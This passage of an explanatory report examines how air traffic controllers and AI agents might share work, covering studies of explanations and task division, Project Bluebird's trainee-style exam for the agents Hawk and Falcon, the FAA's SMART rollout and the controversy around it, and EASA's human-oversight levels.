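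In one mode, the assistant announced that it was taking over a task and gave the controller five seconds to object. Controllers called this much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant started it. They asked to see changes five or six minutes ahead so they could fit the assistant's actions into their own plans, and one said three minutes was uncomfortable. Controllers can read a notice that early when they have a quiet moment, but an explanation that arrives with a five-second countdown takes their attention away from whatever they are doing.

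The design from the workshops displays a brief notice when something changes and gives further reasons on request. The notice is meant to show what has changed, which flight it affects, why now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it. Controllers did not ask for longer or more frequent explanations, but they also wanted a mark on the radar display beside anything the assistant had altered.

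One participant said, "You don't want to lose time by checking", but checking is how people catch errors. Suppose an explanation takes six seconds to read, the agent is wrong once in 100 advisories, and reading the explanations lets the controller catch an extra one in ten of the agent's errors. The controller would have to read 1,000 explanations, which takes 100 minutes, for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile if the error would have led to a loss of separation, but it leaves the controller less time to watch other traffic.

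The workshops concerned non-critical tasks and did not measure effects on performance, so they are evidence only of what experienced controllers would tolerate. Requirements could be stricter for conflict advisories, which leave less room for error.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations are useful in complex situations. ARTIMATION's participants mostly found the heat map and storyboard less useful in them. Jose and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on four experienced ship's officers and heard the opposite view. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the path was self-explanatory, while another expected explanations to save time when several ships were involved. The form probably matters, since one sentence about the deciding factor takes less time to read than a storyboard. But four people's first impressions are weak evidence, and the officers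 were unsure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. In one encounter, three of the four rejected the system's proposal because they wanted to talk to the other ships first, and no explanation of the proposal could have changed that.

Giving people explanations only on request, which might avoid overload, did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did in the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. Students could choose the fuller display for each mission and did so about 41 per cent of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult. In the second experiment, about a quarter never chose it.

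In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers (ATCOs) about a hypothetical agent. Seven of the eight would not need an explanation when the advice matched their own view, while half would want one if they disagreed with it. If they doubted the system in general, five saw no point in an explanation, and one said that distrust would make any explanation unconvincing. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and several suggested features such as a "Why?" button or a switch to turn explanations off.

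If controllers asked for explanations only when advice looked wrong, as they predicted, the explanations would mainly stop them from rejecting sound advice. They would do little about unsound advice that looked right, because controllers would not ask about it. For example, a controller and an agent that had both overlooked the same third aircraft would agree. Permanently displaying a short list of the aircraft the agent had considered would avoid relying on the controller to ask, but none of these studies tested whether a busy controller would notice an aircraft missing from the list.

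## How should the work be divided between controller and agent?

Explanations are useful only to a controller who still has a part in the decision, and the size of that part depends on how designers divide the work. They have four main options, which would treat the two airliners on crossing routes differently:

| Design | Who handles the crossing pair | Best argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Division by function | The agent finds the conflict and the controller solves it | Each does what it is good at, and a person chooses every instruction |
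| Division by flight | The agent controls both aircraft while the controller handles other traffic | The controller keeps doing the whole job, but for fewer aircraft |
| Shifting division | The controller handles the pair in quiet periods and the agent does in busy ones | Help comes when the controller needs it, and skills stay in use |
| Joint work | Both work on the solution | Each may catch what the other misses |

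### The agent detects, the controller resolves

Dividing the work by function is closest to current practice, since controllers already have conflict detectors, and it leaves them the problem solving they are good at. Developers can also automate one function at a time, starting with routine ones such as transferring aircraft to the next sector, so that controllers get used to each.

This assumes that taking detection away from controllers leaves their problem solving intact. NASA tested the assumption in a May 2015 simulation, which Mercer, Gomez and colleagues describe in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*. Eight retired US controllers, with an average of about 25 years' experience, each ran a high-altitude sector. In one condition they looked for conflicts themselves and made a keyboard entry whenever they found one. In the other, the radar display hid all the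 traffic until the automation detected a conflict, then showed every aircraft with the conflicting pair highlighted.

The researchers measured how often controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds of detection:

| | Automation detected the conflict | Controller detected the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 49% | 59% |
| Current traffic levels | 46% | 56% |
| 20 per cent more traffic | 51% | 64% |
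| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| At least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

Controllers also solved conflicts differently depending on who or what found them. Screen recordings showed that controllers who had found a conflict themselves fitted the solution into a larger plan, and sometimes waited so that a later instruction would work better. When the automation presented the conflict, they tended to fix it at once and think less about what came next, which Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix".

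The difference in speed is harder to interpret. The experiment blanked the screen, which no real detector does. When the traffic reappeared, its labels sometimes overlapped, so controllers may have had to separate them before solving the conflict. Controllers who were slow to make the keyboard entry would also have seemed to solve the conflict faster than they did.

Urgency may matter even more. When controllers had detected a conflict themselves, they often solved it less than 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation, but they very rarely left it that late when the automation had detected it. They may have acted faster on the conflicts they detected because they had less time. Automatic detection could therefore slow their response and still leave a larger safety margin. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. It gives good reason to think that detection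 and resolution are connected, but it does not show that separating them makes traffic less safe.

### Does dividing tasks make controllers passive?

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) raise a stronger objection in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*. They argue that when work is divided by function, the controller and the agent have to wait for or check each other's work. A controller may need as long to check a proposed solution as to solve the conflict from scratch. The agent is then like a trainee who needs an experienced controller alongside. As the agent takes over more functions, the controller is left monitoring, and is less aware of the situation and out of practice when the agent needs help.

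This argument rests partly on research into the drawbacks of a high degree of automation, but little of it covers professionals. De Rooij and colleagues also cite controllers who reported that their skills had faded when traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those reports support the claim that skills need practice, but they also count against any design that takes traffic away from controllers, including the one De Rooij and colleagues prefer. The argument is also weaker against an agent that only detects conflicts, because the controller still has to solve them all.

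In 2023, Young and Stanton proposed an alternative called the "cliff-edge" principle. They argued that people should keep control of a function until software can perform it without any human involvement, and then hand it over completely. Before that point, software should only gather and analyse information. Applying the principle strictly to air traffic control could delay further automation for decades.

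De Rooij and colleagues propose avoiding the delay by limiting which flights the agent handles instead of which functions it performs. The agent would do the whole job for a few simple flights and take on more flights as it improved. They compare this to driverless taxis that operate only in certain parts of a city. The controller and the agent would work in parallel, each handling their own aircraft.

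### Which flights should the agent have?

Gijs de Rooij developed this idea in a 2025 dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, working with controllers from Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre. The centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over the Low Countries and north-western Germany.

Delegating flights that cross the sector at a constant level saves the controller little work, because these flights rarely need an instruction. They are the obvious ones to delegate for the same reason, but there are few of them. In 25 minutes of real traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg, only 12 of 88 flights had no planned level change, or 32 if flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet are included. An agent that handled half the traffic would therefore also need to take on flights that require real decisions.

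A flight's own path is also a poor guide to its difficulty. De Rooij had 15 controllers rate the complexity of 36 flights, placed one at a time in snapshots of real traffic, and mark which other aircraft contributed to it. The controllers largely agreed. Most of the aircraft they marked had levels that overlapped with the flight's and would come within 10 miles of it. A level flight through a stream of climbing traffic may therefore be harder to handle than a long descent through empty airspace.

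De Rooij recommends leaving doubtful cases with the controller, because a hard flight may exceed the agent's abilities, while giving the controller an easy one wastes only a little effort.

### When each controls one of the aircraft

Sharing a sector creates what de Rooij calls *mixed conflicts*, in which the controller directs one aircraft and the agent directs the other. Today, one controller can usually move either aircraft. At sector boundaries, written agreements about routes and levels keep most aircraft apart. In a shared sector, the agent's aircraft may be anywhere among the controller's. The controller may hardly have looked at them, and the agent has no information about the controller's plan. If both try to solve the conflict, their solutions may cancel out, much as two individually sound plans did at Überlingen.

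De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describe three ways to deal with a mixed conflict:

- The controller solves it, or hands over the second aircraft so that the agent controls both. Solving it keeps the controller's plan intact but requires attention to an unfamiliar aircraft.
- The agent proposes a solution for the controller to approve or veto. This brings back the checking that division by flight was meant to avoid.
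- The agent steers its own aircraft around the controller's. This saves the controller work but excludes solutions that move the other aircraft, which may be better.

Mixed conflicts would be most common halfway through a gradual changeover. If the agent gets a share *p* of the flights at random, about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs are mixed. That is 18 per cent when the agent has a tenth or nine-tenths of the flights, and 50 per cent when it has half.

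Designers can reduce the number of interactions between the controller's aircraft and the agent's by assigning both aircraft in a likely interaction to the controller or both to the agent. But if one aircraft interacts with a second and the second with a third, all three have to stay together. In dense traffic, such a chain might include most of the aircraft in the sector and leave few to divide.

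### What controllers chose to delegate

De Rooij and colleagues first tried dividing the work by flight with six Maastricht controllers. Each controller handled the same 95-minute simulation, which had 104 flights, with between 15 and 30 aircraft in the airspace at once. They could delegate any flight to the agent and take it back at any time. Colours on the display suggested whether the controller or the agent should handle each flight, based on a different rule for each controller. The agent could change its aircraft's flight levels but not their routes, and it left conflicts between its aircraft and the controller's for the controller to resolve.

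Most controllers largely ignored the suggestions. Together they delegated 77 per cent of flight time but still issued 51 per cent of the instructions. They often took control of an aircraft briefly to give it a more direct route, which the agent could not do, and then handed it back. The number of flights an agent controls may therefore greatly overstate how much work it saves.

All six controllers said they paid less attention to the agent's aircraft, although they knew they were still responsible for them. Only one conflict between a controller's aircraft and an agent's came close enough to trigger a short-term alert. It surprised the controller, who had not noticed the agent's aircraft in "a sea of blue aircraft". Another controller delegated nearly everything, then began redirecting flights by hand and called it a test of the automation. The researchers suspected the controller was bored.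 Dividing the work by flight can evidently make controllers passive too if they delegate enough of the traffic.

### Keeping interacting flights together

For a later experiment, de Rooij fixed the division in advance and improved the agent, which could now give direct routes and point out mixed conflicts. Fourteen Maastricht controllers with 6 to 33 years' experience handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with the agent controlling about half the flights. The controllers could not take over the agent's aircraft.

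In the *flow-based* scheme, the agent handled flights with level changes of less than 5,000 feet, plus Amsterdam arrivals and departures. In the *interaction-based* scheme, de Rooij used a simulation to predict which aircraft would come near each other and, where possible, assigned both aircraft in a pair to the controller or both to the agent.

One mixed conflict in the flow-based scheme caused particular trouble. Amsterdam arrivals must normally reach 25,000 feet 10 miles before a point near the Dutch border. The agent did not have this rule, so it aimed for them to reach that altitude at the point itself.

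Suppose an arrival is flying at 420 knots and descending at 2,500 feet a minute. It takes about 86 seconds to cover the last 10 miles and descends roughly 3,600 feet in that time. It is still at about 28,600 feet where it should be at 25,000 under the procedure. If the controller has a westbound aircraft crossing there at 28,000 feet, the two are about 600 feet apart instead of 3,000.

The easiest solution was for the arrival to start descending about a minute and a half earlier, as the procedure required. But the controller could not instruct it to, and the agent did not act on mixed conflicts, so the controller had to turn the westbound aircraft off its route. In the experiment, six controllers steered aircraft clear of the area in good time. The other eight each got a short-term conflict alert, mostly because of these late descents.

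No such alerts occurred with the interaction-based scheme, in which the controllers handled the Amsterdam arrivals and started their descents earlier. Under this scheme, they also used a measuring tool to check fewer mixed pairs and more pairs of their own aircraft. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred it, two preferred the flow-based scheme and three had no preference. The total distance flown was almost the same under both schemes. Workload ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the flow-based scheme happened to leave the controllers with 63 per cent of the traffic instead of 46.

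The alerts are weaker evidence for the interaction-based scheme than they appear. They came mainly from one flaw in the agent, which 14 people encountered in the same traffic. The flow-based scheme might have worked much better with an agent that followed the local procedure. De Rooij recommends both schemes, because procedures cannot prevent every interaction.

Neither experiment compared division by flight with division by function, so neither tested the claim that division by flight keeps controllers more alert. De Rooij also designed the agent not to fail, but one of its aircraft accidentally did not climb when told to. Most controllers seemed surprised and could not immediately tell whether the agent, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. They may have the same trouble returning to manual control as someone who supervises a whole sector, at least for the aircraft they have not been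 following.

Almost all the controllers in de Rooij's experiments wanted to be able to take over any flight. Many also wanted to "nudge" the agent, for example by asking it to start a descent early. Such controls would have solved the Amsterdam conflict easily, but they would also give controllers more reason to watch the agent. De Rooij's final recommendation combines two of the designs. The agent would handle simple flights entirely. For the rest, software would help gather and analyse information, and the controller would make the decisions.

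### Changing the division during a shift

A fixed division of work may give the controller too little help at the busiest time of day and too little to do at night. The controller changes the division in *adaptable* automation, as in the first Delft experiment, while the system changes it in *adaptive* automation.

Adaptable automation keeps the controller in charge, but deciding what to delegate is extra work. People also tend to keep the interesting tasks, even those that software does better. Adaptive automation avoids both problems but needs a trigger, a measurement that tells it when to change:

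- *Performance* triggers respond to signs such as slow or poor decisions. They measure what matters most, but they come into effect only after performance has dropped.
- *Physiological* triggers use signals such as brain activity or eye movements. These give a continuous reading without interrupting the controller, but they are noisy, and stress and useful concentration can be hard to tell apart.
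- *Self-report* triggers use the controller's own ratings of workload or fatigue. They are cheap and easy to understand, but a controller has to stop and answer, which is hardest when help is most urgent. Students' ratings have also been an inconsistent guide to whether they will miss a conflict.

De Rooij's dissertation describes a 2019 study of professional controllers in which a system used brain activity and eye movements to reset the degree of automation every five minutes. Performance and satisfaction improved, but the system had only two settings, so it often gave too much help or too little.

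Every change also takes time, because the controller has to find out which tasks or aircraft have moved. If this takes 30 seconds and the agent then saves the controller 10 seconds of work a minute, the change saves time overall only after three minutes. If a brief peak triggers the change, the controller may spend the peak learning the new division of work and then have to relearn the old one during the quiet period that follows. Handing work back is even riskier when the agent does it because it cannot handle the traffic, since the controller then gets the hardest traffic with the least preparation.

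Designers could make changes less frequent, or announce them several minutes ahead, as the controllers in the CODA workshops wanted. But to give early notice, the system must predict high workload. Traffic forecasts might help, while measuring the controller's present state can only show that workload is already high.

In the 2026 study *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, controllers worked with high automation, switched abruptly to today's tools, then switched abruptly back to high automation that malfunctioned. The high automation included a tool that solved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. In the third phase, this tool marked some conflicts as handled without solving them. The researchers found no significant difference between the three phases in performance, the controllers' satisfaction with their own work, an expert observer's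 ratings or a measure based on brain activity.

This is weak evidence that controllers cope well with such changes. Only 20 took part, and technical problems ruined the recordings of three. All the controllers went through the phases in the same order, so practice could have hidden any harm. The performance score was also strange, because it divided the observer's rating by both the controller's own rating and the time the controller took to answer a question on the screen. If an observer gave two equally quick controllers 4 out of 5, one who rated their own work 2 would score twice as high as one who rated it 4. The score also did not count missed conflicts.

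The brain measure separated each controller's best moments from their worst, and its correlation with the performance score over time was 0.5. That makes it a possible trigger for changing the division of work, but the researchers picked out those moments afterwards and fitted their model to complete recordings. A working trigger would have to identify such moments as they happened. Only 16 per cent of the worst moments came during the malfunction, compared with 42 per cent in each of the other phases, so a system that changed the division whenever the performance score was at its lowest would have reacted least often when the automation was failing. The changes in the study followed a timetable, so it did not test how well any trigger works.

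### Working on the same conflict

In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues propose a "hybrid" with no fixed division of work. People and AI work as one unit, exchange information continuously and change roles as the situation requires, while the controller keeps the final say. They use "teaming" for arrangements in which people and AI have separate, usually fixed roles.

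The idea is most attractive for difficult conflicts, where the best solution may depend on both the agent's calculations and what the controller has heard from pilots. A controller who has been working on the problem throughout also doesn't have to take over suddenly when the agent reaches its limits.

Pham and colleagues set out a concept and its design principles but do not show that it works better than the alternatives. Several of their examples also resemble designs they want to move beyond. In one, the AI proposes a new route and the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. In another, the AI handles routine communication while the controller makes the critical decisions. Fluid roles could also make it unclear who is watching a particular aircraft, whereas de Rooij's simulator showed this by the aircraft's colour.

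De Rooij suggests a more specific form of joint work, in which the controller thinks of a solution first and the agent then looks for a better one. If the controller is about to turn an aircraft left, the agent might show that a right turn would give the same separation with less delay. It would not mention small improvements, to avoid annoying the controller. The controller would still find conflicts and plan ahead, two tasks that the NASA simulation suggests are closely linked, and the agent would check the controller's solutions.

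The main danger is that controllers would plan less carefully, expecting the agent to catch their mistakes. The design would also save them little time, since they would still do all the original work. It is therefore better suited to handling the difficult flights that stay with the controller than to increasing the traffic each controller can handle.

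## How are AI agents being tested and introduced in real air traffic control?

Controllers have long worked with imperfect software, and how they handle today's tools is probably the best guide to how they would treat an AI agent. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers handle these tools in two UK operations rooms. They watched controllers on shift and trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, which is also building AI agents.

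### Learning where a tool goes wrong

One controller described a tool that displayed many potential conflicts around any aircraft the controller wanted to climb. At least half "were never conflicts", and the controller had to become good at weeding those out. Another said that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on" but was wary of certain situations after being "caught out" in them. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of when to trust a tool its *trust contours*. Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others, and they keep revising their judgement of which situations those are.

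*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers decide when to check a tool. They remember unusual cases in which a tool needed checking, and share them with colleagues. They know something about how the tool works, and when in doubt they compare it with other tools. They also learn in training never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. Controllers who know how a tool works can explain many of its errors. For example, the area controllers' conflict detector uses the clearances that controllers have already issued, so it may warn of a conflict that the controller's next instruction will remove.

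These accounts help explain why US controllers could tolerate conflict alerts that were false about half the time. But they record only what controllers said and did, so they don't show how often the controllers were right. A controller who wrongly dismissed a true warning but was lucky enough to avoid an accident might sound just as confident about recognizing false ones.

Procter and Rouncefield argue that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak. Those weaknesses are easiest to learn when errors are common and follow a pattern. A controller who sees 50 proposals a shift would see five errors a shift from a tool that is wrong once in ten, but only one every 20 shifts from a tool that is wrong once in 1,000, and the next error may have a different cause. Twenty controllers using the more reliable tool would see about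 one error a shift between them, so sharing tips matters more as agents get better. A software update could also make some of that knowledge out of date.

### Trust in colleagues and in training

Controllers in the UK work in *watches*, groups that share the same shift pattern for long periods and learn one another's habits. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, controllers may leave some agreements unspoken and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster. With a newly qualified colleague, they tend to state their intentions explicitly and work more formally. They also track how busy their neighbours are so they can choose a good moment to ask for something.

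Trust in the institution gives controllers a minimum level of trust in each other. A controller who has never worked with a colleague still knows that the colleague has passed the same training and qualified on that sector. Personal experience then adds to that trust or subtracts from it.

An agent could disturb these arrangements. If an agent controlled the neighbouring sector, a controller could not tell from its voice that it was near its limit. Unspoken agreements might stop working, because the agent would act only on what someone had entered into the system. Cross-checking would be less useful if the agent and the conflict detector used the same flight-path predictions. Watches already differ in how they use their tools, so one watch might use an agent as a backup while another turns to it first for solutions.

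Procter and Rouncefield did not watch anyone work with an agent, so these concerns are based on reasoning. Some have technical remedies, such as a display of the agent's workload and plans. The agent's lack of a licence is a more basic problem, because controllers know what a human colleague had to do to get one.

### Putting agents through a trainee's exam

Carvell and colleagues have tried to fill this gap by adapting the first course that NATS gives its trainees. No agent of this kind is in charge of live traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe ARGOS, a prototype that Eurocontrol is developing, as the system that has come closest to automating controllers' decisions, but it was not yet in operation when they wrote.

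The trainees' course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. UK regulations set its objectives, 39 of which instructors can assess by watching someone control traffic. Project Bluebird rebuilt the exercises in its own simulator and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which objectives to apply to agents. Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the test exercises are hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

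Each test consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches, grades each area of competence as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and explains the grades in writing. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor may forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of errors.

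The project tested its two agents, the rule-based Hawk and the route-optimising Falcon, in January 2025, and tested a revised Hawk that August:

| Area | What the instructor looks for | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart even if no further instruction comes | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate, well-timed turns, climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
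| Planning | Plans that allow for later traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed with its neighbours | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Communication | Correct radio phrases and responses to pilots | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human factors | Attitude to training and resilience after mistakes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

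Falcon did well at coordination because its designers made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement of every plan. In January, Hawk did not get three aircraft to their agreed levels, and one missed by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers then changed Hawk to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, but both failed on safety. The assessor's comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents would have received full marks on an academic benchmark that counted only losses of separation. The instructors assessed whether the aircraft would have stayed apart if a pilot had responded late or the wind had changed.

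The grading depends on human judgement, so the project checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some controlled by trainees and others by agents. Their agreement on the ranking was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is far better than chance, and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. But a grade could still depend on which instructor gave it, which is one reason to have an assessor review the reports.

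Hawk's improvement also calls for some caution, because some of it may be specific to the test exercises. The assessors' comments on the first test guided the changes, and the retest appears to have used the same three exercises. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### What a pass would leave open

Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is weak statistical evidence because, by the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about two losses an hour. Trainees face equally short tests, but their instructors have also watched them for months, and people who handle one crossing conflict well usually handle similar ones well. An agent might pass all three exercises and then fail at something no trainee would get wrong, such as an unusual sequence of turns that its rules don't cover.

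The course is also only the start of a controller's training, and human trainees must then complete more advanced courses and qualify on a real sector. The agents sent their instructions through a software interface, so they did not have to notice when a pilot misheard or asked for help. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, whereas controllers often have to renegotiate them.

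Most importantly, the agents worked alone, so the exam does not test whether a controller can recognise an agent's bad proposals, whether its proposals come early enough to be useful, or whether it leaves the traffic in a state that a person can understand. An agent could pass every part and still be a poor partner because its plans were sound but too complicated to follow. Hawk fails as a controller but might be a useful adviser if the person reviewing its proposals added the missing safety margin. Nobody knows whether it would be, because finding out would require a different test, in which controllers and agents run the exercises together and some of the agents' proposals are deliberately unsound.

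Carvell and colleagues plan to release a public training sector with its own exercises, which would let other developers try their agents on the same traffic. They also describe applying human-factors criteria to machines as a critical part of their future work.

### What SMART does

The largest introduction of AI in air traffic management is happening in the United States, but it is for a different job. The FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. Air Space Intelligence is building SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million, which also covers replacing the FAA's old traffic-flow software.

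SMART advises traffic flow managers. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where too many aircraft are due at once. It then recommends different routes or departure times. It does not separate aircraft or send instructions to pilots. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for separation.

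The FAA also says that SMART identifies potential "conflicts". From the agency's description, these seem to be clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, some of which exist while the aircraft are still at the gate. They are not pairs of aircraft that will come closer than 5 miles.

According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI system's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Airlines can also choose whether to accept a new route.

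SMART could still affect controllers' work. If it reroutes a dozen flights around a storm, they will enter another controller's sector. A good forecast would spread traffic more evenly and leave controllers less hurried, but a bad one could overload an otherwise quiet sector. The controller there might never learn that software had proposed the change.

### The dispute over SMART

Officials argue that better forecasts let people solve problems before they become urgent. At a House hearing at the start of December, FAA head Bryan Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the agency's weather information showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. He also stressed that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres.

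By 10 November, the FAA had credited SMART with rerouting 180 flights, fewer than four a day, and saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The time saved totals about 30 hours. These figures measure efficiency, and the averages do not show how many reroutes made a flight longer. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

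Delta Air Lines said that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). This 86 per cent acceptance rate does not show whether the 50 recommendations were good or the other eight were bad.

The critics in Congress, mostly House Democrats, object more to how the FAA has introduced the AI tools than to the idea of using them. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause because they had seen no safety evaluation or training plan. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their claim that some front-line staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that another group asked the Government Accountability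 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out whether the FAA had measurable standards for safety and reliability. That group also questioned the decision to begin in some of the country's most congested airspace.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has neither endorsed nor opposed SMART. It said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Controllers' lack of involvement matters less than it would for a tool that proposed turns, because they are not SMART's main users. They still handle the resulting traffic, though, and the UK studies suggest that people who work with a system every day are often the first to learn its weaknesses.

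The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford said it did so because airlines and others wanted to try the tool on more routes. At the December hearing, he said validation with airlines was still under way. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none but mentioned a safety officer working on the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

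The critics have a strong case here. Keeping SMART separate from controllers' systems limits the harm a fault could do, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are good. An agency can extend a trial to collect more data, but if it hasn't set benchmarks beforehand, it is hard to say what result would lead it to end the trial.

Other criticisms are weaker. Lawmakers have worried that SMART could "hallucinate" safety-critical information, but that word usually refers to text-generating models that make things up, and news reports describe SMART as predictive AI. It is more likely to produce a forecast that looks precise and turns out wrong. The critics' letter of 24 November also mentioned the nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor. The Atlanta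 Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that Bedford traced the failure to a contractor's installation of a new router in Arkansas, which set off a flood of messages that overloaded old copper lines. The lawmakers' question about what would happen if SMART itself failed is still fair, especially once facilities have planned their staffing around its forecasts.

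### What regulators expect of the human

European guidance makes the human's role depend on the level of AI:

| EASA level | What the AI does | The human's role | The crossing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Makes the decision | The agent suggests a turn and the controller decides |
| 2 | Takes decisions automatically | Oversees the AI | The agent turns the aircraft while the controller supervises |
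| 3 | Runs with "advanced automation" | May be remote or absent | The agent turns the aircraft with nobody at the display |

On this scale, SMART most resembles Level 1. A Bluebird agent in charge of a sector under a controller's supervision would be at Level 2. EASA calls the supervisor's role at Level 2 "human oversight" (quoted in AIN, 2024). The term leaves unspecified how much time the controller has to intervene, which is the hardest part. It covers both a controller who has five seconds to object and one who sees each change five minutes ahead.

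EASA has proposed more detailed specifications in response to the part of the European Union's AI Act that includes a rule on human oversight. The rule requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Awareness alone is unlikely to help much, since students who knew that an aid would sometimes fail still followed many of its errors. A regulator could instead ask for evidence of performance, such as the share of planted errors that controllers catch in a realistic simulation.

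These requirements are not yet final. According to Unmanned Airspace, the first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 in general terms, and EASA planned a second for 2026 that would apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. The guidance that extends to Level 3 was still a "proposed" issue in September, when EASA (2026) summarised its approach for other regulators.

In the United States, Philip Smith, Emilie Roth, Nadine Sarter and colleagues wrote human-factors guidance in 2025 for bringing AI and machine learning into FAA systems. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among works that warn that controllers who become pure supervisors could lose the skills they no longer use. An oversight rule that only gives controllers the right to intervene does not address this risk, because they may no longer have the skills to take over.

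### Keeping skills that controllers rarely use

When controllers fail to step in during a half-hour experiment, the cause is mostly inattention. Skills fade over months or years, and this may affect even a controller who is watching closely. Such a controller may see the conflict in time but take too long to find a solution, or choose one that causes trouble in the next sector.

UK controllers must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to stay qualified on their sectors. The rule is meant to give even experienced controllers regular practice. It works as long as they spend those hours making decisions, but an agent could make many of those decisions for them. Suppose a controller normally solves ten conflicts an hour, or 140 in 14 hours. If an agent solved 19 out of 20, the controller would solve only seven, but would still meet the requirement if those hours counted in full.

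A regulator could count only hours of hands-on controlling, or set a minimum number of conflicts that a controller must solve without help. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between roles, keeping some hands-on work, and training controllers in the agent's methods and limits. Nobody has tested how much of any of these measures is needed. Nobody knows whether 14 hours of hands-on controlling would be enough for a controller who supervised for the rest of the month, or whether simulator sessions full of difficult traffic would preserve skill better than quiet hours on a real sector.

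Hands-on work also uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so support for it will be hard to win where staff are scarce. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and many controllers work mandatory overtime. If a service used an agent to let each controller handle more traffic, practice alone would not prepare controllers to take over when the agent failed. A controller who is well practiced with 15 aircraft may be unable to take over 30. The service would need a way to reduce traffic quickly when the agent failed, or a limit on how much traffic it accepted from the start.

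New controllers might never acquire the skills that their older colleagues are trying to keep. Experienced controllers can judge an agent's plan because they have made thousands of their own. A controller who had mostly supervised agents would have less to compare a plan with.

### Who answers for a proposal?

AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that the lawmakers who wanted a pause in October also asked how the FAA would assign responsibility if a SMART recommendation contributed to an accident or a near miss. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* quotes Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, as saying of the tool's users that "they are the decider, they are the judge". This means users can reject a recommendation, but it doesn't show that they have the means to judge one. A facility manager, for example, can compare a new route with local knowledge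 but cannot check 200 streams of data.

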